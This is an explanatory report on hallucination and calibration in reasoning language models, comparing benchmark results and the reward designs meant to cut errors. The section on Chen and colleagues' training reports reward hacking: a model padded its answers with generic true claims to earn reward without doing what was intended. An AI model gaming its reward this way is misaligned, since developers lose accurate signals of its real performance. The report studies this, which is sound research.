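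Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of questions attempted was about 19 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and its share answered correctly was about one point lower. If it otherwise answered as Gemini 3 Pro did, only about one in 20 of the answers it dropped had been right, though rounding makes this figure very rough. Gemini 3 Pro must have been giving many answers that were rarely right. A higher threshold for answering could remove these while losing few correct ones, provided the model's confidence was a good guide to which answers were likely to be wrong.

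OpenAI made a similar change later in the year. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the conditional rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The error share therefore fell by at least 45%, whatever the exact accuracies. If Astra's index at maximum effort was about 43, the value Artificial Analysis listed for the next-lower effort setting, then correct answers rose from about 58% to 62% and wrong answers fell from about 39% to 19%.

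### Where the trade still appears

Anthropic's Claude models come closer to the o3 pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a conditional rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. As shares of all questions, correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points. The marginal accuracy was therefore 50%, the index didn't change and precision fell by one point. This is a very small exchange of precision for recall, and on 6,000 questions a difference of 1.8 points is only just outside what chance could produce.

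Opus 5 gained more from answering more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5's conditional rate was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's, because it answered more often when uncertain. Its index still rose by 7 points, so its correct answers must have risen by 7 points more than its wrong ones. The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was similar, with correct answers up 7 points and wrong answers up 2. Precision rose slightly because the extra answers were right more often than the old ones.

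The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI also fit the experiments on thinking time. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 across all of Artificial Analysis' tests, and it answered more readily. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol and probably answered less readily. But the models in each pair may also differ in training, and two pairs are not much evidence.

Opus 5, like GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1, performed nearly the same at its highest effort settings. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it with 61% accuracy and an index of 37 at maximum effort, and 60% and 35 one step below. At maximum effort, it thus answered one more question correctly and one fewer incorrectly per hundred, a difference within rounding error. By contrast, two models with similar accuracy, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, can differ in error share by 15 points.

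### The leaders in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark. It removed the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, corrected some, and added new ones, leaving 3,000. It also changed the grading model. Most models score lower on this version, so its results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

By early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score. It scored 54 at high effort, with a conditional rate of 11%. If *N* is the net score as a fraction, accuracy follows from

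c = (N + h) / (1 + h)

This gives about 59% correct and 5% wrong, a precision of 93%, which shows that high accuracy can coexist with few errors. A year earlier, on an easier set of questions, the two most accurate models at launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each answered 39% correctly. Grok 4 answered about 39% wrong and GPT-5 about 49%.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means it got 22% wrong. It gave fully right or wrong answers to about 90% of the questions, compared with about 63% for Carbon. Fable 5.1 therefore answered 27 points more of the questions than Carbon and got 9 points more right, a marginal accuracy of roughly 35%. This is a little lower than the 41% for o3 over o1 on PersonQA. Fable 5.1 would be a better choice than Carbon only for a user who deducts less than about half a point for a wrong answer.

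The leaders therefore still differ greatly in how readily they answer, and even two Gemini 4 models differ. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest conditional rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three and so was at most 46. By the same formula, Argon got at most about 48% of the questions right and between 2% and 4% wrong. It made slightly fewer errors than Carbon, but its share of correct answers was at least ten percentage points lower.

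A model can also have a very low rate because it knows very little. On the original questions, the lowest rate in August and September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined to answer almost everything. The open model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is a milder case, as it had become cautious without matching the recall of the best closed models. In spring 2026, its conditional rate was 25%, far below GPT-5.5's. But its index was no higher than the third-place score of 20, so its accuracy was at most about 36%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5.

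### Size, data and changes to the test

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training. Developers rarely disclose the size, training text, or training rewards of their closed models. Greater size could explain much of the rise in accuracy. In its June report on Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a strong relationship between accuracy and size among open models. It had earlier suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy might come from more parameters and more pretraining computation.

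If larger models store more facts, they can give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones even if reasoning training does nothing for recall. Reasoning training could even have increased guessing in these models, with the added knowledge hiding the effect. Sharp falls in errors at nearly constant accuracy, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, are harder to explain by size. They suggest that Google changed when the model answers rather than abstains, but they do not show whether it used reinforcement learning, different examples or some other method.

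The test has also changed over time. Fable 5's index rose from 40 in June to 43 in August. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models and reported that scores rose slightly across the updated tests. Opus 5's conditional rate was 50% in launch coverage, but its August scores imply about 62%. One leaderboard in early 2026 listed a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.1, whose launch scores imply 49%. Differences of a few points between models tested months apart are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

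Fable's scores also include answers from an older Claude model, because Anthropic routes requests that its safety system flags to that model. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks when it tested Fable 5, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The scores therefore reflect the combined system that customers use, but are less clear evidence of how Fable alone behaves.

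### Claims in long answers

Long answers can contain errors that a test of one-line questions can't detect. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports the share of incorrect claims for seven models without web browsing: four from the GPT-5 family, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, from 1.1% to 9.6% on its questions about objects, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on the biographies from FActScore. These are error rates per claim, so they measure precision, not how much true information an answer contained.

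The GPT-5 family's hallucination rate can be as low as about 1% on LongFact, which asks about well-documented topics. *HalluHard*, a benchmark released in February 2026, asks for specialised details and requires a source for each claim. On its questions about research papers, 87.3% of the claims from GPT-5 with thinking counted as hallucinated.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. After each answer, another model writes a natural follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources in its answers. A judge then searches the web for up to five rounds and reads the full text of pages or PDFs where it can.

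A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination because the cited source has to support the claim. This makes the rates much higher than a simple error rate would be. The benchmark's designers give the example of a claim that correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. To check the judge, two graduate students labelled more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97% of the sources and 88% of the content, where the students agreed with each other 93% of the time.

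### More reasoning and longer answers

More reasoning made the answers longer and more detailed. On legal questions, the number of different sources among the sampled claims rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high effort for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 647 without reasoning to 920 at high effort for GPT-5.2. In the experiments on thinking time, precision still held steady for Opus and improved for GPT-5.2. The benchmark can't measure a gain in recall because it counts at most five claims per answer.

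The effect of thinking on hallucination rates varied by developer and subject. Across the four subjects, thinking lowered GPT-5's average rate from 71.8% to 64.8%, and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from legal questions, while its rate on medical guidelines barely changed (72.7% to 74.0%). DeepSeek-V3.2's average hardly changed, but the share of its programming answers with invented packages or functions rose from 67.8% to 74.6%. With 600 answers per version, that increase is probably not due to chance.

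On the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates also rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. A model that has already cited a false source may treat it as established. An early wrong answer can similarly persist through a long chain of thought, although in a conversation the user can see the mistake.

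A separate set of 350 short questions helps explain when models guess. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. HalluHard suggests that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. On obscure items, a lower threshold for answering would add some recall but also many errors.

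### The effect of web search

Web search gives a model new information, so it can raise precision without making the model say less. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with thinking and web search answered 95.1% of questions correctly. About 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so there is almost no room left for a trade between errors and correct answers.

Search helped less on HalluHard. The table shows hallucination rates without and with search. For programming, the rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package or function, so the overall average combines two kinds of error.

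| Subject | GPT-5.2 with thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Chance could explain the two small increases, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus on programming, but not the large improvements on research papers and medical guidelines. About three in ten of Opus's claims on those last two subjects still failed.

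On research papers, search made invented sources much less common. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share of claims whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links in their search results. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedic pages. This probably explains why GPT-5.2 still attributed so many details to papers that didn't contain them.

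## Rewards and answering rules that change the balance

Even without web search, a developer can change how a model uses the information it has by rewarding different behaviour in training or by setting a rule for when the model answers. Some of these methods, such as a higher threshold for answering, reduce errors only by giving up some correct answers. Others seem to produce more correct answers and fewer errors.

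### A reward for factual long answers

After finding that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision in long answers than their non-reasoning counterparts, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason about facts. They did this in three steps:

1. Llama 4 wrote about 7,000 questions, modelled on real chatbot requests and on existing fact-seeking prompts.
2. For 3,000 of the questions, the small model wrote ten answers, each with a chain of thought. The researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest precision.
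3. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four answers to each.

VeriScore takes about two minutes to check one answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

The reward for an answer is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

*T* is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that search results support. *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail with diminishing returns, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

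The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported gets 0.5 for precision, while one with 50 claims, all supported, gets 0.98.

For example, suppose μ is 0.1, a long answer has 40 supported claims out of 59, and a short one has 15 out of 19. Suppose also that both beat the original model's answer.

| Answer | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
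|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (68% precision) | 0.667 | 3.71 | 0.767 | 0.804 | 1.138 |
| Short (79% precision) | 0.750 | 2.77 | 0.850 | 0.878 | 1.127 |

The short answer scores higher until λ reaches 0.1, when the long answer's extra detail outweighs its lower precision. The relevance bonus adds as much to the score as about ten points of precision. If only the long answer had received the bonus, it would have scored higher even with λ at zero.

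The formula also implies that adding a claim to a long answer with precision *P* raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being supported is above roughly *P*²/(*P* + λ). At a precision of 70%, this threshold is 70% when λ is zero, 69% when λ is 0.01 and 61% when λ is 0.1, so even the largest of these weights discourages wild guesses.

### What the training changed

The table gives averages over the same six sets of prompts that the researchers used to compare existing models. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

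| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
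| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues chose the model trained on precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail (λ = 0), as their main result. Training raised both its precision, from 45.0% to 68.1%, and its detail level, from 23.5 to 29.0 supported claims.

With μ held at 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones per answer. Developers can therefore tune the balance by changing λ. About 71% of the extra claims were supported, compared with about one in five of the extra claims that QwQ made over Qwen 2.5. But the win rate fell below half, meaning that GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

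This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing what the developer wanted. Rewarding precision alone already encouraged the model to include less relevant facts. When the reward also included detail but not relevance, precision and detail both rose, but the win rate dropped to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true but general statements.

Some of the main model's gain may also come from making easier claims. On Factory-Hard, its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer and its precision from 22.2% to 54.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 47.1% of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned so many obscure facts from this training, and more likely learned to make safer claims. On LongFact, the number of supported claims per answer hardly changed (36.8 to 37.2) while precision rose from 60.0% to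 79.4%, so the model mostly dropped unsupported claims. GPT-4o preferred its answers on that set 65.2% of the time.

No human checked the claims. The final tests used the original VeriScore and GPT-4o, while training used other models for the same jobs. This reduces the risk that the model learned the quirks of one checker, but both used the same checking method.

### Rewarding facts that the model already has

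In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided searching during reinforcement learning by preparing the checks in advance. They sampled eight answers to each training question from a pretrained model, split them into claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist of facts the model could produce. They used both the supported and refuted claims to train a small second model that scores how likely a claim is to be true.

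During reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer was a weighted sum of three scores, plus smaller terms for quality, format and length. Checklist recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision counts only the items that the answer states or contradicts, and is the share of those it states correctly. Truthfulness is the average score from the second model. The table shows how the weights affected Qwen2.5-14B's results on two tests of long answers.

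| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 68.5% |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 68.1% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 43.4% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 76.1% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 79.3% |

Training on truthfulness alone raised precision but sharply reduced recall, at least on LongWiki. Training with the balanced weights improved both measures over the untrained model on both tests, although there is still a trade-off between precision and recall among the trained models.

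The checklist contains only facts that the model had already produced in one of eight attempts, so the gain in recall probably comes from stating known facts more reliably. This agrees with the evidence that models store many facts they often fail to recall. The method also worked on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A suitable reward can improve both recall and precision without any reasoning. In a version of Qwen2.5-14B that answered without a chain of thought, LongWiki recall rose from 54.8% to 70.8% and precision from 54.8% to 58.0%.

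These recall figures use the quota scheme, so they ignore supported claims beyond a fixed number. Automatic graders also produced all of them.

### Scoring an abstention above an error

Short questions allow a simpler reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of reinforcement learning on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. In the two-level version, a correct answer scored 1 and everything else, including an abstention, scored −1. In the three-level version, an abstention scored 0 instead. The table averages closed-book results on CRAG and three other question sets, with abstentions and precision calculated from the published figures.

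| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-level | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-level | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-level | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-level | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

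The two-level reward produced more correct answers and more wrong ones, the pattern OpenAI described for o3. The marginal accuracy was 31% for Llama and 39% for Qwen, close to o3's 41% on PersonQA. Precision barely changed because these models were already wrong so often that the extra answers were about as accurate as the original ones. This shows that an outcome reward on factual questions can cause such a pattern, though it doesn't show what happened inside o3.

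The three-level reward cut Llama's wrong answers by 33 points and its correct answers by only one point. A higher threshold for answering would, by itself, normally reduce correct answers by more. The training probably also improved recall, as it did in the two-level run, and this made up for most of the correct answers lost to the higher threshold. Qwen's wrong answers fell by 48 points and its correct answers by four.

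The team also tried teaching abstention by fine-tuning. They asked each training question 256 times, labelled it "I don't know" if every answer was wrong, and trained the model on these labels together with the ordinary answers. Llama then got 19.9% of questions right and 33.5% wrong, both worse than with the three-level reward.

Changing the score for an abstention moves the threshold for answering. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values of *r* with Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

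| Score for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each correct one. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones. About 63% of the answers lost were correct, as expected for answers with a confidence between 50% and 75%. Once the poor guesses are gone, a larger reward for abstaining just trades recall for precision.

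### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, a developer can teach it to state how sure it is and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had Qwen2.5-7B give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

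If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, however, a model could do better by giving wrong answers on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected score of about −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, scores 0.

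Damani and colleagues trained one model with this reward and another with an ordinary outcome reward, both on questions from HotpotQA. They removed some of the supporting passages that came with the questions. The results on "other tests" are averages over six test sets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
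|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Outcome and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy and made stated confidence far more reliable. Prompting was not a substitute, since telling the outcome-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34. On the other tests, the confidence stated by the model trained with the confidence reward was still off by 21 points on average.

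This training alone hardly changes the balance between correct and wrong answers, because the model still answers every question, but it makes a later answering rule more effective. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the reward is equivalent to training for every threshold at once. At a threshold *t*, let a correct answer score 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. Answering then has a positive expected score when confidence is above *t*, so a model with confidence *q* answers at every threshold below *q*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer scores *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one −*q*²/2. Doubling these gives the reward above. The three-level reward in *TruthRL*, by contrast, trains for a single threshold of 50%.

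A developer could also weight some thresholds more heavily than others, such as high ones for medical use. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a model can't increase its reward by misstating its confidence, whatever non-negative weights the developer chooses.

### Rewarding true steps in the reasoning

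An outcome reward can reinforce false statements that appear on the way to a right answer. Li and Ng designed a method called FSPO to prevent this. A separate model compares each sentence of the chain of thought with Wikipedia passages about the question, and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for a correct answer. Training also makes contradicted sentences less likely even when the response's reward is above average, and supported sentences more likely even when it is below average.

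Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Mathematics scores also rose. HaluEval offers a choice of two answers, so greater caution can't explain that gain. Some of it may come from learning to follow the test's instructions, since the model did no better than chance before training. But training on the same data with only an outcome reward produced a smaller gain, so the sentence scores also contributed. Li and Ng don't count abstentions, so it's unclear how much of the TruthfulQA gain comes from declining to answer.

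FSPO helped less in a later test. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, applied it to three small reasoning models that answered questions from a supplied text. The accuracy score rose from 44.9% to 54.2% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 1.3 and 0.2 points for two Qwen3 models.

They also confirmed the problem that FSPO addresses. Training with an outcome reward made the distilled model's final answers more faithful to the text but its chains of thought less faithful. To test whether such errors matter, they took cases with a right answer but a false step and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on that step. The distilled model without this training gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions, although they had kept only the hardest of five for each case.

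A model can exploit rewards for individual steps by filling its reasoning with correct sentences that add nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore deducted points for sentences that repeated earlier ones. They also cut off the reasoning at the first unfaithful sentence and had the model try again from there, which gave the training a better continuation to compare with the bad one. The distilled model's accuracy score rose to 62.3%, and the share of its answers that were faithful to the text rose from 66.2% to 79.8%. These gains were for reading a text, which is easier to check than facts recalled from memory.

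### Rewarding shorter reasoning

If long reasoning encourages a model to answer when it shouldn't, rewarding shorter reasoning might help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that models often noticed missing information within the first quarter of the chain of thought and then kept going. Its authors' reward, called SURE, is

R = 0.5 + 0.5c − 0.5(n − k)/n

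where *c* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions the missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then correctly abstains scores about 0.63. If it stops after 12 sentences, it scores 0.92.

Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this training raised correct abstention by about 15 points and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points, probably because it also cut reasoning that the models needed.

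However, abstention may have improved mostly because the training rewarded it on unanswerable questions, as in the earlier experiments with unanswerable problems, rather than because the reasoning became shorter. About 60% of the training examples were unanswerable. A reward that ignored length also improved abstention, with a loss of 2 points of accuracy, and left the reasoning on unanswerable questions nearly as long as before (1,170 tokens against 1,261). Most of the tests used incomplete questions, so they provide little evidence about facts that a model can't remember.

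### Confidence thresholds

A developer can also add an answering rule after training. The simplest is to ask the model for its confidence in each answer and discard answers below a threshold. This can't add correct answers, so it can raise precision but not recall. How much precision improves for a given loss of recall depends on whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

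A common measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, a confidence threshold is useless because it discards right and wrong answers in equal proportion. Damani and colleagues found 50% for their model with the outcome reward, both on HotpotQA and on the other tests. With the confidence reward, they found 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the others. A threshold would then remove a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, but it would still lose many right ones.

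The threshold also works as intended only if the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model overstates its confidence by 21 points, answers that it gives with 75% confidence are right only 54% of the time. A developer can correct a constant error by raising the threshold, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the error varies with difficulty. Models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the gap grew as questions became harder. On an easy version of one task, which accepted answers within 20 years of the right one, they were underconfident, with 80.5% confidence and 92.0% accuracy. A threshold that works on easy questions would therefore let through too many errors on hard ones.

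It is less clear whether reasoning training improves or worsens calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than comparable models without reasoning training, and the 2026 study also found that their confidence tracked accuracy more closely. But the outcome reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* worsened calibration outside the training task, and Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning increased overconfidence on SimpleQA. These results can all be true because reasoning can help a model detect its uncertainty, but a reward that ignores confidence does not train it to report that uncertainty. On obscure facts, a longer chain may only produce more support for a guess.

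The confidence threshold for answering doesn't have to be fixed in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that rewards like the one in *TruthRL* build in a single attitude to risk, which may not suit every user. It describes a method that trains a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier attempt at this failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. If such training works well, users could choose their own balance between precision and recall.

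### Agreement between repeated answers

Another rule is to ask the same question several times and abstain when the answers disagree. This doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence, but it multiplies the compute needed per question.

Choosing the most common of several answers can also raise accuracy, because occasional errors are outvoted. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested this on CRAG with increasing numbers of attempts. With the untrained Llama model, correct answers and abstentions increased while errors fell. After ordinary fine-tuning or two-level reinforcement learning, the model almost never abstained, and voting reduced its errors much less. With many attempts, both trained versions made more errors than the untrained model.

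In that test, the model abstained only if "I don't know" won the vote. A rule that required a minimum level of agreement among the answers could work even for a model that never abstains, as long as its guesses vary. But agreement would be an imperfect guide for reasoning models, given the calibration errors that Yao and colleagues found.

Damani and colleagues took repeated answers from a model and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than ordinary voting. But outside its training task, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. If it gives one year 70% and another 60% for the same question, at least one figure must be too high.

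A reasoning model's internal activations may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these activations at the point where the chain of thought ends and the answer begins. On factual questions, the classifier's estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, including on tests it had not been trained on. The paper also cites evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will abstain much better than it predicts whether the model is right. Overconfidence may therefore come partly from how models report and act on their uncertainty, which training can change, and not only from what they know. For now, reading the activations requires access to the model's weights, so users of closed models have to rely on stated confidence or repeated answers.
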